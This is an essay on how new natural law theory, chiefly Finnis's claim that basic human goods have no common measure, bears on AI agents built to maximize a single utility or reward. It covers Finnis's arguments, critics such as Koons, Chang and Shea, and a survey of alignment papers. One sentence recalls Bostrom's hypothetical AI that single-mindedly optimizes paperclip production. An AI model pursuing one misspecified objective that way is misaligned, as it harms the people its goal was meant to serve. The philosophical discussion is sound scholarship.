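# The New Natural Law Objection to Utility-Maximizing AI

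## Basic goods, utility and reward

New natural law theory is a school of moral philosophy that grew out of a rereading of Thomas Aquinas in the 1960s. Its members hold that there are several basic human goods, including life, knowledge and friendship, each worth pursuing for its own sake and none reducible to another. The legal philosopher John Finnis, a member of the school, concluded that these goods have no common measure, and that an instruction to bring about the greatest net good therefore makes no sense. Much research in artificial intelligence describes the ideal agent as one that maximizes a single number. The new natural law objection to utility-maximizing AI applies Finnis's argument to this ideal. Finnis aimed his argument at moral philosophers, judges and economists, so extending it to machines needs a separate defence.

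### The theorists and their list

Germain Grisez started the school with a 1965 commentary on the passage in which Aquinas sets out the first principles of practical reason, or reasoning about what to do. Tollefsen's *The New Natural Law Theory* lists his first collaborators as Joseph Boyle, Finnis and Olaf Tollefsen; Robert P. George, Patrick Lee and others joined later. Their best-known work defends strict prohibitions. Grisez argued in 1970 that abortion, euthanasia, capital punishment and intentional killing in war are all wrong, and the school holds that every lie is wrong too. One can reject all of these conclusions and still press the objection to utility maximization, but they explain why the theorists care so much about measurement. If a large enough total of good could outweigh the deliberate destruction of a life, any of these prohibitions could be overridden.

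Finnis published his own list of basic goods in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980). It has seven entries:

- life, which takes in health and safety as well as survival
- knowledge, wanted for its own sake and not for its uses
- play, meaning any performance with no point beyond itself
- aesthetic experience, whether of a landscape, a dance or one's own handiwork
- sociability, which runs from bare peace between people up to full friendship
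- practical reasonableness, the good of choosing well and shaping one's own character
- religion, by which Finnis means a concern with whatever order or origin lies behind the world, a concern he thinks even an atheist can have

Finnis kept revising his list of basic goods. *Natural Law and Legal Reasoning* (Finnis, 1990) includes aesthetic experience under knowledge and broadens play to excellence in work and play. He added marriage later still, after deciding that it was distinct from both friendship and the handing on of life. He does not claim that the number seven is special, and the objection does not depend on the exact list, because two basic goods with no common measure would be enough to raise it.

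Finnis deliberately leaves pleasure off the list. He borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined a machine that would give a person floating in a tank any experiences they liked, on condition that they plugged in for life. Finnis thinks a sensible person would refuse, because people want to make discoveries and have friends, and the feeling of having done so is no substitute. The omission matters here because pleasure is an obvious candidate for a common unit in which all the other goods might be measured.

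When Finnis calls the goods equally basic, he means that each is self-evidently good, that none is merely a part of another or a means to it, and that each can reasonably seem the most important to someone attending to it. Someone who is drowning thinks of life, and games and scholarship seem optional. A scholar may put knowledge first for decades and then give up the career to nurse a sick spouse. On Finnis's account, the scholar's plan of life has changed, but the goods themselves were never ranked. Because life is a precondition of the other goods and practical reasonableness directs their pursuit, he later softened the wording slightly to say that there is no *single* objective hierarchy.

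Practical reasonableness is a basic good that also governs how a person pursues the others. Finnis gives it nine requirements: having a coherent plan of life, not arbitrarily discounting any basic good, not arbitrarily discounting any person, staying detached enough from particular projects to survive their failure, keeping one's commitments, being efficient, never choosing directly against a basic good, serving the common good of one's communities, and following one's conscience. Efficiency comes closest to maximizing, but the other eight requirements limit it.

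### Consequentialism and the missing scale

Consequentialism is the view that one should choose the act or rule with the best overall consequences. Finnis associates it with aggregative maximization, which means adding up the goods and harms into one total and choosing whatever makes that total largest. A city council using this method to decide whether to spend its money on a hospice or a concert hall would assign one number to the comfort of the dying and another to the enjoyment of music, and compare the two.

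The method is also used outside moral philosophy. In 1990 Finnis directed his criticism at the economic analysis of law, whose practitioners judge legal arrangements by the total wealth they produce, measured by what people would be willing and able to pay to get what they prefer. This field is closer to AI than utilitarian ethics is, because AI researchers took much of their account of rational choice from economics.

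Goods are *incommensurable* when they cannot be measured on a common scale. Two options are *incomparable* when neither is better and they are not equally good. For Finnis, the problem of incommensurability is that reason supplies no calibrated scale for weighing the goods and bads at stake in a choice. He thinks everybody faces this problem in ordinary decisions, such as whether to spend an evening going to a lecture, reading a good book, seeing a film or talking to friends. On Tollefsen's account, no basic good offers everything another offers and more. He adds that the same usually holds within a single good, so two ways of pursuing knowledge may have no common standard.

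Natural law theorists disagree about whether the lack of a common scale for the basic goods makes it impossible to compare them. Some, as Shea reports, take the goods to be incommensurable in a sense strong enough to exclude any measurement or comparison, while others do not go so far. The dispute matters because an agent that compares options without a common unit is in a much better position than one with no basis for comparing them at all.

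### Utility functions and rewards

A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes so that preferred options have higher expected utility, which is the average of their possible outcomes' numbers, weighted by probability. For example, a commuter might assign 10 to arriving on time, 6 to arriving ten minutes late and 0 to arriving an hour late. The bus is always ten minutes late, so its expected utility is 6. The train is on time seven days in ten and an hour late on the other three, so its expected utility is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. A commuter with this utility function takes the train. A commuter who prefers the dependable bus must have a different utility function.

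A *scalar reward* is the single number that scores a system's output or action during training. It is like a mark on an essay returned without comments. If a dull, accurate essay and a lively, careless one both get 14 out of 20, the pupil learns that they are worth the same but not why. Utility and reward are closely related, and writers on AI often switch between them without saying so, but a utility function describes what an agent prefers, while a reward is a signal that trainers use to shape a system. What the trained system then pursues is a separate question.

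AI researchers came to think of ideal agents in these terms partly because "human values" is a vague phrase and a machine needs something it can compute. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) traces the solution to rational choice theory, the framework on which modern economics rests. (AI alignment is the project of getting AI systems to act reliably in accordance with the values of one or more people.) The theory assumes that people act to satisfy their preferences as fully as they can, that their choices reveal those preferences, and that a number can express how much they prefer each outcome. Mathematicians and economists supported this by proving that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms can be represented as maximizing expected utility. The framework also allows for mistakes. In the version most common in machine learning, the probability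 of choosing an option rises exponentially with its expected utility, and an adjustable parameter sets how reliably people choose the best option, from choosing at random to always choosing optimally.

Alignment researchers took this model of human beings and made it a standard for machines. They knew that people often fall short of expected utility theory, but according to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, they traditionally assumed that a sufficiently advanced AI system would not, and that any solution to alignment therefore had to be compatible with the theory. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject that assumption. They also list the possible incommensurability of human values among the things that utility functions leave out, so the worry is already present in AI research that does not draw on Aquinas.

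*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) cites the best-known example of what can go wrong, Nick Bostrom's superintelligent AI whose programmers set it to optimize the production of paperclips. One natural reading is that the programmers picked the wrong quantity. The paper also argues more generally that nobody could specify a complete utility function, because no physically possible computer could map and evaluate every possibility. Finnis's objection, if it carries over to machines at all, would apply even to an agent with unlimited computing power and well-meaning programmers, because on his view there is no quantity of overall human good for them to pick.

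### How common the assumption is

An objection to maximizing one number matters little if few people in AI work that way. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, August 2026), by researchers from Google, universities and elsewhere, tries to identify the theory of value that alignment research takes for granted. The researchers started with four papers on training AI systems from human preferences and on building helpful assistants, each with more than a thousand citations. They collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite these four, sorted them by citation count, and kept 94 after excluding those that mentioned value alignment only in passing.

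Two of the co-authors then read each paper against a rubric of thirteen questions, including whether the paper defines value, whether it treats values as measurable, whether it treats them as preferences or as principles, and whether it uses utility maximization. The rubric also covered *monism*, the view that a single value such as happiness explains the worth of everything else, and *pluralism*, the view that several things are good in themselves. Each question had two possible answers and a "not applicable" option. The main results follow, with the annotators' agreement rate for each question.

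| What the paper does | Share of the 94 papers | Annotator agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 89% |
| Uses utility maximization, openly or implicitly | 87% | 84% |
| Lets preferences stand in for values | 82% | 86% |
| Neither defines nor describes "values" | 79% | 75% |
| Describes values thinly, without social context | 66% | 53% |
| Treats values as fixed over time | 53% | 51% |

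The top of the table is the part relevant to Finnis. It shows that 87 percent of these papers use the apparatus he would object to, and about four in five do so without saying what they mean by a value. The 87 percent is partly to be expected, because three of the four starting papers are about learning from human preferences or feedback, a method in which, as Smart and colleagues themselves say, utility maximization is inherent. Papers that cite them will mostly use it too. The sample also stops at 2024, which leaves out two years of very fast change.

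The agreement figures also warrant caution. Smart and colleagues report an overall average of around 85 percent, but their rates for individual questions average about 70 percent. The 84 percent agreement on utility maximization is weaker than it sounds, because two annotators who each said yes to 87 percent of papers at random would agree roughly 77 percent of the time. Annotators agreed in only 54 percent of cases on monism versus pluralism, the question closest to the natural law dispute, so any count of monist papers in the sample deserves very little weight.

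Smart and colleagues nonetheless conclude that anyone who aligns models by optimizing preferences is committed to believing, among other things, that values are monist. That seems too quick, since a teacher who marks essays out of 20 may do so simply for convenience and need not think that accuracy and liveliness are the same kind of value. Some alignment researchers also say that they take no side. Smart and colleagues quote a 2018 paper in which Leike and colleagues describe their approach as agnostic about the ethical paradigm, provided there is enough feedback to learn from. A large part of the dispute is whether a method that reduces everything to one number can be neutral between Finnis and his opponents.

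The word "pluralism" is also ambiguous. Smart and colleagues tie it to differences between cultures, and they describe what they call the pluralist turn in alignment as an effort to accommodate people with diverse viewpoints. Finnis thinks the basic goods are the same for everyone but lack a common measure even within one person's life, as when someone chooses between reading a book and spending the evening with friends. His difficulty would therefore remain even if a developer gave each user a separate reward function fitted to that user's outlook.

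If he is right that the basic goods have no common measure, is an agent built to maximize one number confused, dangerous, both or neither?

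## Why Finnis calls "the greatest net good" senseless

The charge of confusion comes from *Natural Law and Natural Rights*, where Finnis (2011) argues that an instruction to maximize good has no content. He makes the argument in eight pages, dating from the first edition of 1980, on efficiency, the sixth of his nine requirements of practical reasonableness. In a postscript to the second edition, he substantially corrects the next section, on never choosing directly against a basic good, but says the efficiency section can stand.

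Finnis took much of his ethical theory from Grisez, as his preface acknowledges. According to *Moral Absolutes vs. Utilitarianism/Consequentialism/Proportionalism*, a guide to Grisez's writings, Grisez became interested in consequentialism in 1966, when he was starting research for a book on abortion. He noticed that almost everyone who argued for legalizing it relied on a method of moral judgment that he found questionable. Finnis's notes refer readers to Grisez's longer attack on that method, *Against Consequentialism* (1978).

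### What Finnis allows people to weigh

Finnis thinks that people who waste their opportunities by using inefficient methods act unreasonably, and he lists many situations in which it makes sense to measure and compare consequences. If some damage to a person is unavoidable, stunning is better than wounding, wounding than maiming, and maiming than killing. A remedy that heals and relieves pain is better than one that only relieves pain, because it offers everything the other does and more. Cost-benefit analysis can compare techniques for reaching a fixed objective, such as two ways of building the same bridge. Where it is reasonable to have a market in something, prices provide a common measure. Someone committed to a life of scholarship can measure many benefits and drawbacks against that commitment, as can a country that has resolved to fight a war.

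Finnis allows that it is reasonable to maximize the satisfaction of a wide range of preferences and wants, provided that one discounts the preferences of sadists and rules out projects involving certain intentional killings, frauds or manipulations of personality. His notes also exempt judges who ask how deciding the present case a certain way would bind them in later ones. He thinks such judges are consulting their society's established commitments rather than adding up good.

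In most of these cases, a single good in a single person, a price, an objective or a commitment sets the scale before the weighing starts. Finnis also allows people to prefer basic goods such as life to merely instrumental ones such as property, which is easy to explain because property is worth having only for the sake of other things. But he also says it is reasonable to prefer human good to the good of animals. He gives no reason here, and this looks like a ranking of different kinds of good without a unit for measuring them.

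### The argument in five steps

Finnis calls the consequentialist instruction to bring about the greatest net good "not so much false as senseless", whether people apply it to single acts or to general rules. Someone can obey a false direction, such as a signpost pointing the wrong way, and end up in the wrong place, but nobody can obey a senseless one. He compares trying to bring about the greatest net good with trying to add together the size of a page of his book, the number six and the mass of the book, a sum that has no right or wrong answer.

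This is a different complaint from saying that the sum is too long. Nobody will ever count the grains of sand on a beach, but there is a definite number of them. Finnis does think that consequentialism is unworkable in practice, notoriously so, but he regards this as the lesser fault. His main argument runs as follows:

1. Anyone who is to choose the option with the greatest net good must add up the goods and harms in each option and compare the totals.
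2. The adding is possible only if human beings have one well-defined goal, which he calls a dominant end, or if their various goals have a common factor, such as the satisfaction of desire.
3. Human beings have no dominant end.
4. Their goals have no common factor that could serve as the measure of good.
5. So "the greatest net good" has no definite meaning, and nobody can follow an instruction to maximize it.

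Chess has a dominant end, winning, so a player can judge every move and piece by how much it adds to the chance of winning. Finnis thinks only an inhumane fanatic would look at human life this way. He expects the religious objection that people exist solely for the glory of God or for eternal friendship with God. He answers that people can show that glory and that love in any aspect of human flourishing, through countless different plans of life. The religious goal therefore does not single out one kind of good for everyone to maximize.

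Finnis also questions the idea that satisfied desire is the common factor in what is good. If "good" means satisfied desire, and every desire has the same initial claim to satisfaction, then a desire to keep other people ignorant counts for as much as a love of knowledge. He asks what reason anyone who sees that knowledge is good could have to accept this. He raises the same objection to counting the desire to live by sheer whim, and desires that focus on pain, hatred or the destruction of others. A utilitarian might call such desires symptoms of mental illness and leave them out of the total, but Finnis thinks this is often a disguised moral judgment that doesn't come from the calculation.

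These examples support a different conclusion from the one he draws. If it is wrong to give the sadist's desires equal weight, then a theory that does so is a bad theory, but "satisfy as many desires as possible" is still an intelligible instruction. The complaint must be that satisfied desire is not the same thing as good. By the same argument, developers who train AI systems on people's preferences may be maximizing something real and mistaking it for human good, but their talk of maximizing still makes sense.

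Finnis separately doubts whether desire and enjoyment are measurable. He had already used Nozick's experience machine to argue that pleasure is not the whole of human good. He now adds that anyone who subtracts pains from enjoyments has to assume that pain is just a low level of pleasure, as cold is a low level of heat. That is implausible, because a person with a toothache at a wonderful concert feels both the pleasure and the pain, not a moderate level of pleasure. He points out that some consequentialists have tried to maximize enjoyment and others to minimize pain. The negative utilitarians found the two aims so hard to combine that they treated good results as morally irrelevant and aimed only at the least evil.

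Finnis also thinks that desires differ in kind. One can compare wanting a cup of tea now with wanting a cup of coffee now, but he sees no way to compare either with wanting to be a fine scholar, a good father or a true friend. Tea is a poor example, because hardly anyone would give up a true friend for even ten thousand cups, and that looks like a very firm ranking even if no number of cups equals one friend. His argument is more persuasive in the case of a student who could become either a scholar or a lawyer and asks which desire is for the larger amount of good.

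### Adopting weights and calculating with them

Finnis accepts that people can relate unlike things by adopting a system of weights and measures. A page of his book, for example, might have six times as many square inches as the book has ounces. But he says that adopting such a system is "nothing like carrying out a computation" within it. Suppose a courier company adopts a tariff based on both size and weight. Any clerk can then calculate the price of a parcel, but the company could not work out what the tariff should be just by measuring parcels.

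A small example shows how much depends on this. Suppose that option A gives a person 3 units of health and 1 unit of knowledge, while option B gives 1 unit of health and 3 units of knowledge. Let *w* be the number of units of health that one unit of knowledge is worth. The totals, in units of health, are:

A = 3 + *w*

B = 1 + 3*w*

A has the higher total whenever *w* is below 1, and B whenever it is above 1.

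| Worth of one unit of knowledge, in units of health | Total for A | Total for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | A |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | Tie |
| 2 | 5 | 7 | B |

The two options come out equal, at four units each, only if we choose an exchange rate of one to one between the goods. Someone who measured knowledge in units half the size would credit A with 2 of them and B with 6. Addition would then give 5 for A and 7 for B, although neither option had changed.

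An option with 3 units of each good would beat both A and B at every positive exchange rate, so Finnis can consistently recommend the remedy that heals as well as relieving pain. His difficulty arises only when each option offers more of some good than the other does.

Finnis thinks the exchange rate comes from a commitment, such as the decision to live as a scholar, and that the other requirements of practical reasonableness keep this decision from being blind or arbitrary. His 1990 article on legal reasoning gives the example of a community that lets traffic go faster than 10 miles per hour, and so has decided to treat the resulting risks as not too great. Facts about reaction times and the effects of an impact on the body are relevant to the decision but do not settle it. He thinks a community could reasonably keep to 10 miles per hour and accept the economic cost. But it would be unreasonable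 for a motorist who drives at 60 to argue, after a collision, that the other driver must have been negligent merely for going faster than 10. The community's decision created a standard that people can now apply quite exactly.

Much the same seems true of a reward function that combines several scores. A developer who gives accuracy twice the weight of politeness has set an exchange rate, and can compute totals from it during training without confusion. If Finnis is right, it would be confused to think that the developer had discovered this rate by measuring how much good there is in accuracy and in politeness.

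The distinction between adopting weights and using them also helps with a gap in the second of the five steps. Finnis offers two ways in which goods could add up, a dominant end or a common factor, but one could also accept that the goods are irreducibly different and give each a weight. He would answer that the weights come from a choice, not from the goods. It is harder for him to exclude G. E. Moore's view, which the philosopher Robert Koons mentions in *Incommensurability, Incomparability and Prudence*, that goodness is a single property, present with greater or lesser intensity in each whole combination of things. If Moore were right, a combination of health and knowledge could have a definite amount of goodness even though neither had a fixed weight. Koons does not go that far himself, and Moore never gave a way to measure the intensity, but Finnis's two options do not refute Moore's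 view.

### Whose good, and how to divide it

Finnis argues that even if all these difficulties vanished and human goods did add up, the instruction to maximize would still be incomplete, because it doesn't specify whose good counts. He says that Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, wavered for 60 years over whether he meant to maximize his own happiness or everybody's. Some consequentialists may happen to find their own good in promoting the good of others, but in Finnis's view their method gives them no grounds for criticizing people who pursue only their own happiness.

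Distribution is a further problem. Finnis compares "the greatest good of the greatest number" to a prize for writing the most essays in the shortest time. If one contestant hands in three essays tomorrow and another hands in twelve next week, the rules do not determine who has won. A maximizer has to specify whether the aim is the largest total, the largest average, the best position for the worst-off, or equal amounts for everyone. Suppose that a planner has four schemes for settling an island and, contrary to Finnis's view, can give each settler's well-being a number.

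| Scheme | Well-being of each settler | Total | Average | Worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North shore | 10, 8, 6, 4 | 28 | 7 | 4 |
| South shore | 14, 5 | 19 | 9.5 | 5 |
| East shore | 9, 7, 6 | 22 | 7.3 | 6 |
| West shore | 5, 5, 5 | 15 | 5 | 5 |

The north shore has the largest total, the south shore has the largest average, and the worst-off settler fares best on the east shore. Only the west shore treats everyone equally. More data about the settlers would not help the planner choose among these goals. In Finnis's own examples, a planner who cares only about the total may enslave, torture or exterminate a minority, or even a majority, if that raises the sum, and strict equality may leave nearly everyone much worse off than they could have been.

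A consequentialist can reply by choosing one of the four. "Maximize the average well-being of the settlers" is a definite instruction once the numbers exist. But Finnis shows that the choice needs a reason, and the idea of maximizing does not provide one. His conclusion here is therefore milder than "senseless". He says that the ambition to maximize goods "logically cannot be a sufficient principle of practical reasoning", and this seems right even for someone who rejects everything he says about measurement. He adds that a survey of the alternatives open to a person would never end, and that people make the method seem workable by concentrating on a result they already want.

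### Good answers without a best one

Finnis thinks there is no greatest good to find, so in the 1990 article he says that people who deliberate should look for good answers and reject bad ones, but "should not dream of finding a best answer". He was writing against the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who held that most hard legal cases have a single right answer. Dworkin wanted judges to test a possible ruling by its fit with existing statutes and precedents and by its moral soundness. Finnis thinks a case is hard precisely when the possible rulings rank differently on the two tests. Looking for the best ruling is then like looking for the American novel that is "most romantic and shortest". He insists that a judge with superhuman powers would do no better.

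Finnis's formal illustration compares three rulings. Ruling A fits the law better than B, and B fits better than C, but C is morally sounder than A. Finnis calls this intransitivity, which is not quite accurate. The rankings by fit and by soundness are each consistent, and a circle appears only if the judge uses fit for two comparisons and soundness for the third. Finnis's point still holds, because the judge has no overall ranking.

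Dworkin tried two ways around the problem. He first proposed that judges choose the morally soundest ruling among those that fit the law adequately. Finnis compares this to looking for the funniest novel among those that are short enough. Someone has to decide how short is enough, and a judge deciding how much fit is adequate will have to consider both fit and soundness again. Dworkin later spoke of balancing the two. Finnis replies that without a common measure, an instruction to balance can only mean bearing all the relevant factors in mind and choosing or, in the highest court, hearing the arguments and voting.

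Finnis still thinks reason excludes some options altogether, including enslavement and intentional killing, so he is not a sceptic. He also allows that there may sometimes be a best option. His claim concerns most questions outside technical contexts, and a footnote added later concedes that one option may "dominate" the rest.

Finnis and Grisez also argue for this conclusion from free choice. In *Choice and Consequentialism*, Grisez (1977) argues that "greater good" means nothing if goods are not commensurable, and that if they are, no one can choose the lesser good, so there is no point in telling anyone to choose the greater. Finnis explains the second claim by saying that a reason loses its rational appeal once it proves inferior on a single scale, which leaves no reason against the better option and so no real choice to make.

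But people do knowingly take the worse option, as when a patient refuses an operation out of fear. Finnis accepts in a footnote that someone might act from a motive such as fear of pain, but calls this irrelevant. It seems relevant, because the frightened patient is the sort of person who could use advice to choose the greater good. Luban (1990), in *Incommensurable Values, Rational Choice, and Moral Absolutes*, a reply from the same symposium, accepts that values are incommensurable, though for somewhat different reasons. He denies both that this always prevents a rational decision and that a choice which reason could settle would lack moral significance. The argument from free choice also gives no reason to think that a maximizing machine's score is meaningless, because a program can pick the option with the highest score without being free to pick another.

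### Whether "senseless" is too strong

People appear to compare different goods every day, and the philosopher G. J. Warnock said in 1971 that comparisons of different people's happiness "do somehow get made", however difficult they are. Finnis answers in his notes that Warnock has missed the point, because rough comparison of some goods is commonplace but takes place inside a moral framework that people have already built out of their commitments and relationships. He says the utilitarian makes a sort of category mistake by discarding the nine requirements that built the framework and keeping only the one that works inside it. Grisez's *Christian Moral Principles* (1983) replies similarly that moralists who seem to weigh goods are often judging what is proportionate by moral standards they already hold.

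The 1990 article helps explain why people feel they can weigh such options against each other. Finnis observes that after someone has chosen, the considerations in favour of the chosen option usually seem to outweigh the rest. A person who has just turned down a job to stay near friends may sincerely report having weighed the two, even though the sense that one outweighed the other came only after the decision.

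This answer to Warnock works well for speed limits and scholars, but less well where no earlier commitment seems to be involved. Shea (2022), in *Value Comparability in Natural Law Ethics*, imagines someone who suddenly falls dangerously ill and must choose between dinner with a friend and treatment at a hospital. Shea thinks health objectively matters more here, whatever the patient's opinions or plans, partly because life is a precondition of every other good and a friendship can survive a missed dinner. Finnis could accept all of that, since his *Response* (2012) rules out only a hierarchy "precisely of value". He can say the patient should go to the hospital because death would end friendship too.

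Finnis has more trouble with an example from Koons, who thinks any rational and uncorrupted mind would see at once that preserving an innocent young person's life is worth more than some trivial play. The point about preconditions does not help here, because the player's game does not depend on the other person's survival. Finnis would presumably turn to fairness and ask whether the players would want others to finish a game while they were dying. But the 1990 article says that people applying this test must learn from their feelings which burdens they find too great to accept, because reason cannot measure one burden against another. Finnis would reach the right verdict, but it would depend on how the players happen to feel about games and dying. Koons's explanation, that the life matters more, is easier to believe.

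Finnis's comparison of the basic goods with the page, the number six and the mass of the book also has a weakness. He says that these three share the question "How much?" and that the basic goods share the question "Is this something I should rather be getting/doing/being?" The word "rather" already implies a comparison. Everybody has to choose between seeing friends and reading, a kind of choice that never arises between the size of a page and the weight of a book. "Senseless" is therefore a fair description of an instruction to add up goods without an exchange rate between them, but it is too strong if it also means that one option can never be better than another without a common unit. Russell Pannier took up the question in *Finnis and the commensurability of goods* (1987), which Shea groups with accounts that rank goods by which ones people pursue for the sake of others. Such a ranking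 could show that one good comes before another, but not how much of the first makes up for a loss of the second, so it would not make sense of the instruction to add.

Counting lives is a separate matter, because a choice between one death and five involves several instances of only one kind of good. No exchange rate is needed, and the comparison with pages and masses gives no reason against counting. Finnis nonetheless dismisses the calculation of "one life versus many" as naive and arbitrary. He permits people to prefer lesser damage only when it affects the same good in the same instance, as when a surgeon prefers a patient's broken leg to that patient's death. His reason, given in the 1990 article, is that instances of the basic goods are aspects of human persons, and persons cannot be weighed and balanced. A later footnote calls this a little too blunt, because an option concerning persons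 can sometimes dominate. A lifeboat crew would presumably have such an option if it could save either one swimmer or that same swimmer and four more, but not if it had to choose between one swimmer to the left and five to the right.

So his refusal to trade lives depends on a claim about persons, and someone could accept that claim while thinking that health and knowledge are perfectly measurable. Koons argues that consequentialism requires commensurable goods, so it fails if Finnis is right about the goods, but that one may reject consequentialism without agreeing with him about them. As other grounds for rejecting it, Koons mentions plausible moral limits on what one may do for a good result, John Rawls's appeal to the distinctness of persons, and Bernard Williams's work on personal integrity. These alternatives don't show that Finnis's premise is false, but they remove one motive for believing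 it. They also separate the complaint that a maximizing AI agent's calculations are meaningless from the complaint that it acts wrongly. An agent might count the lives saved accurately and kill one person to save five, and people could still object to the killing.

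## Whether different kinds of good can still be compared

Even if Finnis is right that basic goods such as health and knowledge have no common unit, people may still be able to compare them. A parent can be sure that a child's recovery from meningitis matters more than a finished jigsaw puzzle without being able to say how many puzzles the recovery is worth. The dispute among natural law theorists on this point is hard to follow because they use "incommensurable" for claims of very different strength.

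### Three claims about value

The weakest claim is that no single measurable thing, such as pleasure, makes all good things good. Koons agrees with the new natural law theorists about this, though he criticizes them on most of what follows.

A stronger claim is that there is no *cardinal* scale of value, a scale that measures how much better one thing is than another. Temperature scales are cardinal. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zero points and degree sizes, but if one temperature difference is twice as large as another in Celsius, it is also twice as large in Fahrenheit.

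The strongest claim is that different kinds of good can't be given even an *ordinal* ranking, which shows only whether one thing is better than another or equal to it. A list of finishers in a race is ordinal because it shows who came first but not by how many seconds.

If all value came in amounts of one measurable stuff, those amounts would supply a cardinal scale, so anyone who denies the scale must also deny that there is such a stuff. But different kinds of good could still share a scale, just as a market can set an exchange rate between rice and cloth. A cardinal scale would also put everything in order, but things can have an order without a scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) illustrates this with the Greek geometry from which the idea of incommensurability comes. The diagonal of a square is longer than its side, although no unit, however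 small, goes into both a whole number of times.

Even a single kind of value might not be measurable, as the philosopher Ruth Chang notes in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a 1997 collection on the subject. She gives the example of pleasure, which includes both the luxurious pleasure of lying in the sun and the sharp pleasure of hearing long-awaited good news, and these differ in quality as well as amount. So reducing every good to pleasure would not guarantee that people could compare them all.

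The difference between a ranking and a scale becomes important when outcomes are uncertain. Imagine that Ana would most like to spend the evening with an old friend, would next prefer to read at home, and would least like to sit on a broken-down train. If she sets out, she has a probability *r* of reaching her friend and otherwise gets stuck. Writing *V* for the value of each evening, setting out has the higher expected value when

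*r* > (*V*(reading) − *V*(train)) / (*V*(friend) − *V*(train))

Ana's ranking shows only that the fraction on the right is between 0 and 1. If reading is a tenth of the way from the train to the friend, any chance above 10 percent is good enough, but if it is nine tenths of the way, she needs more than 90 percent. Koons also describes an intermediate case, in which people can rank the gaps between outcomes without measuring them. If Ana knows that the friend beats reading by more than reading beats the train, she should set out at even odds, but she still would not know what to do at 40 percent.

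### What the new natural law theorists deny

In *Value Incommensurability in Natural Law Ethics*, Shea (2023) finds that both the new natural law school and the older, "classical" one hold that the basic goods are incommensurable. The classical theorists think people can still compare these goods, while the new natural law theorists deny it. Shea argues that incommensurability is essential to natural law ethics, but that a natural law theorist could give up incomparability.

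Koons distinguishes two versions of incomparability. The *limited* version, which he finds in the political philosopher Isaiah Berlin and accepts himself, is that some pairs of options have no ranking. The *unlimited* version is that whenever two options offer different forms of good, those goods don't make either option better than the other. Koons thinks the new natural law theorists are committed to the unlimited version. He acknowledges that they let people rank such options on other grounds, such as feelings, earlier commitments, moral norms, or the fact that one good depends on another.

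His evidence consists mainly of three quotations. In a 1987 article, Grisez, Finnis and Boyle deny that any basic good "considered precisely as such" can meaningfully be called better than another. Robert George, a legal philosopher of the same school, extends the denial to particular instances of the goods in the options people face. Finnis goes further and finds incommensurability within a single basic good. He says that holidays at the beach and in the mountains are incommensurable because each has "some intelligible appeal not found in what makes the other appealing". Koons points out that there may be an enormous number of such varieties, and that if none are comparable, people can hardly compare anything. He allows for exceptions, such as musical performances within one tradition, where listeners who know it well might all enjoy a performance in proportion to its skill.

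George's statement is the best evidence of the three. The 1987 sentence is about goods in general, and Finnis's remark about holidays, taken literally, means only that neither holiday offers everything the other does. Someone could agree with that and still think the beach would be better this year.

In the University at Buffalo's *Sanctity of Life and Future of Value Arguments* (2024), an online exchange with several philosophers, Tollefsen describes choosing between a conference, with its discussions and a good dinner, and a weekend at home with his family. He argues that because neither option offers everything the other does and more, "no option has greater goodness than the other." He insists that this is all he means by incommensurability, and that it is not very controversial.

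The first half of Tollefsen's claim is uncontroversial, but the second half does not follow from it. Chang compares commuting by car and by train. The train is more relaxing in one way, because there is no traffic, and the car is more relaxing in another, because it is reliable. But if the tracks are rickety and the trains run at unpredictable times, the car is clearly more relaxing overall. Each option can therefore have an advantage that the other lacks even though one is better overall. Tollefsen needs some further reason why the same cannot be true of goodness as a whole.

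He argues that people who think goods are commensurable cannot explain the pang of regret that even a child feels after choosing. That regret shows that the child has lost something distinctive, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open the possibility that one option is better even though its gains do not cancel the loss of the other. For example, a commuter who rightly takes the car can still miss reading on the train.

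Koons also separates *abstract* comparisons between goods, such as work and play, from *concrete* comparisons between options, such as an hour at the office this morning and another game tonight. In his simplest definition, one good is preferable to another in the abstract if reason favours the option with more of the first good whenever only those two goods are at stake. Hardly anyone would rank work and play this way. But Koons notes that the tenth hour of either in a day is worth much less than the first hour of the other. People can therefore compare many concrete options even when they can't rank the goods involved in the abstract.

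The converse is possible too, because every pair of goods might be comparable even if options involving three or more goods are not. According to Koons, the case against consequentialism requires concrete incomparability, and many of the new natural law arguments support only the abstract kind. For example, Finnis observes that each basic good can seem the most important when one focuses on it, but this gives no reason to think that an hour of work cannot be compared with a tenth hour of playing cards.

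### Great instances and trivial ones

Chang gives the strongest argument for comparability. She holds that every comparison is made in some respect, which she calls a *covering value*. Oranges, for example, are better than apples at preventing scurvy. To test whether Mozart and Michelangelo can be compared in creativity, she introduces Talentlessi, a very bad painter who has the same kinds of merit as Michelangelo but much less of each. Mozart is obviously more creative than Talentlessi. The difference between music and painting does not prevent this comparison, so it cannot by itself make Mozart and Michelangelo incomparable.

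Chang calls an exceptionally fine instance of a value *notable* and an exceptionally poor one *nominal*. She imagines a line of painters from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo, each slightly more creative than the one before. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi. It seems incredible that a slight improvement could make the comparison impossible, so Mozart must be comparable with every painter in the line, including Michelangelo.

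Several philosophers have questioned this second stage, and there is reason for caution. A similar chain would show that Mozart is more creative than Michelangelo, because he is more creative than Talentlessi and it seems equally incredible that one slight improvement could put an end to his lead. Something must change along the way. Chang can say that "better" gives way to some other relation and that the two artists remain comparable throughout, but she then has to explain why comparability survives every small step when superiority does not. (Her candidate for the other relation is parity, a fourth way for things to compare.)

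The first stage does not depend on the chain, and it is enough to refute unlimited incomparability if the basic goods have a covering value of their own. In an earlier paper, from 2022, Shea proposes that this value is their contribution to human flourishing. He defends only partial comparability, meaning that some comparisons between basic goods are objectively true, other things being equal. For example, making up with a former best friend does more for a person's well-being than reading the day's news. In another example, a villain offers a captive the choice between a brain injury that would destroy the ability to use language or form new memories and a bodily injury that would take away the ability to walk or see. Shea expects most people to choose the bodily injury, because mental functioning matters more to how a life goes.

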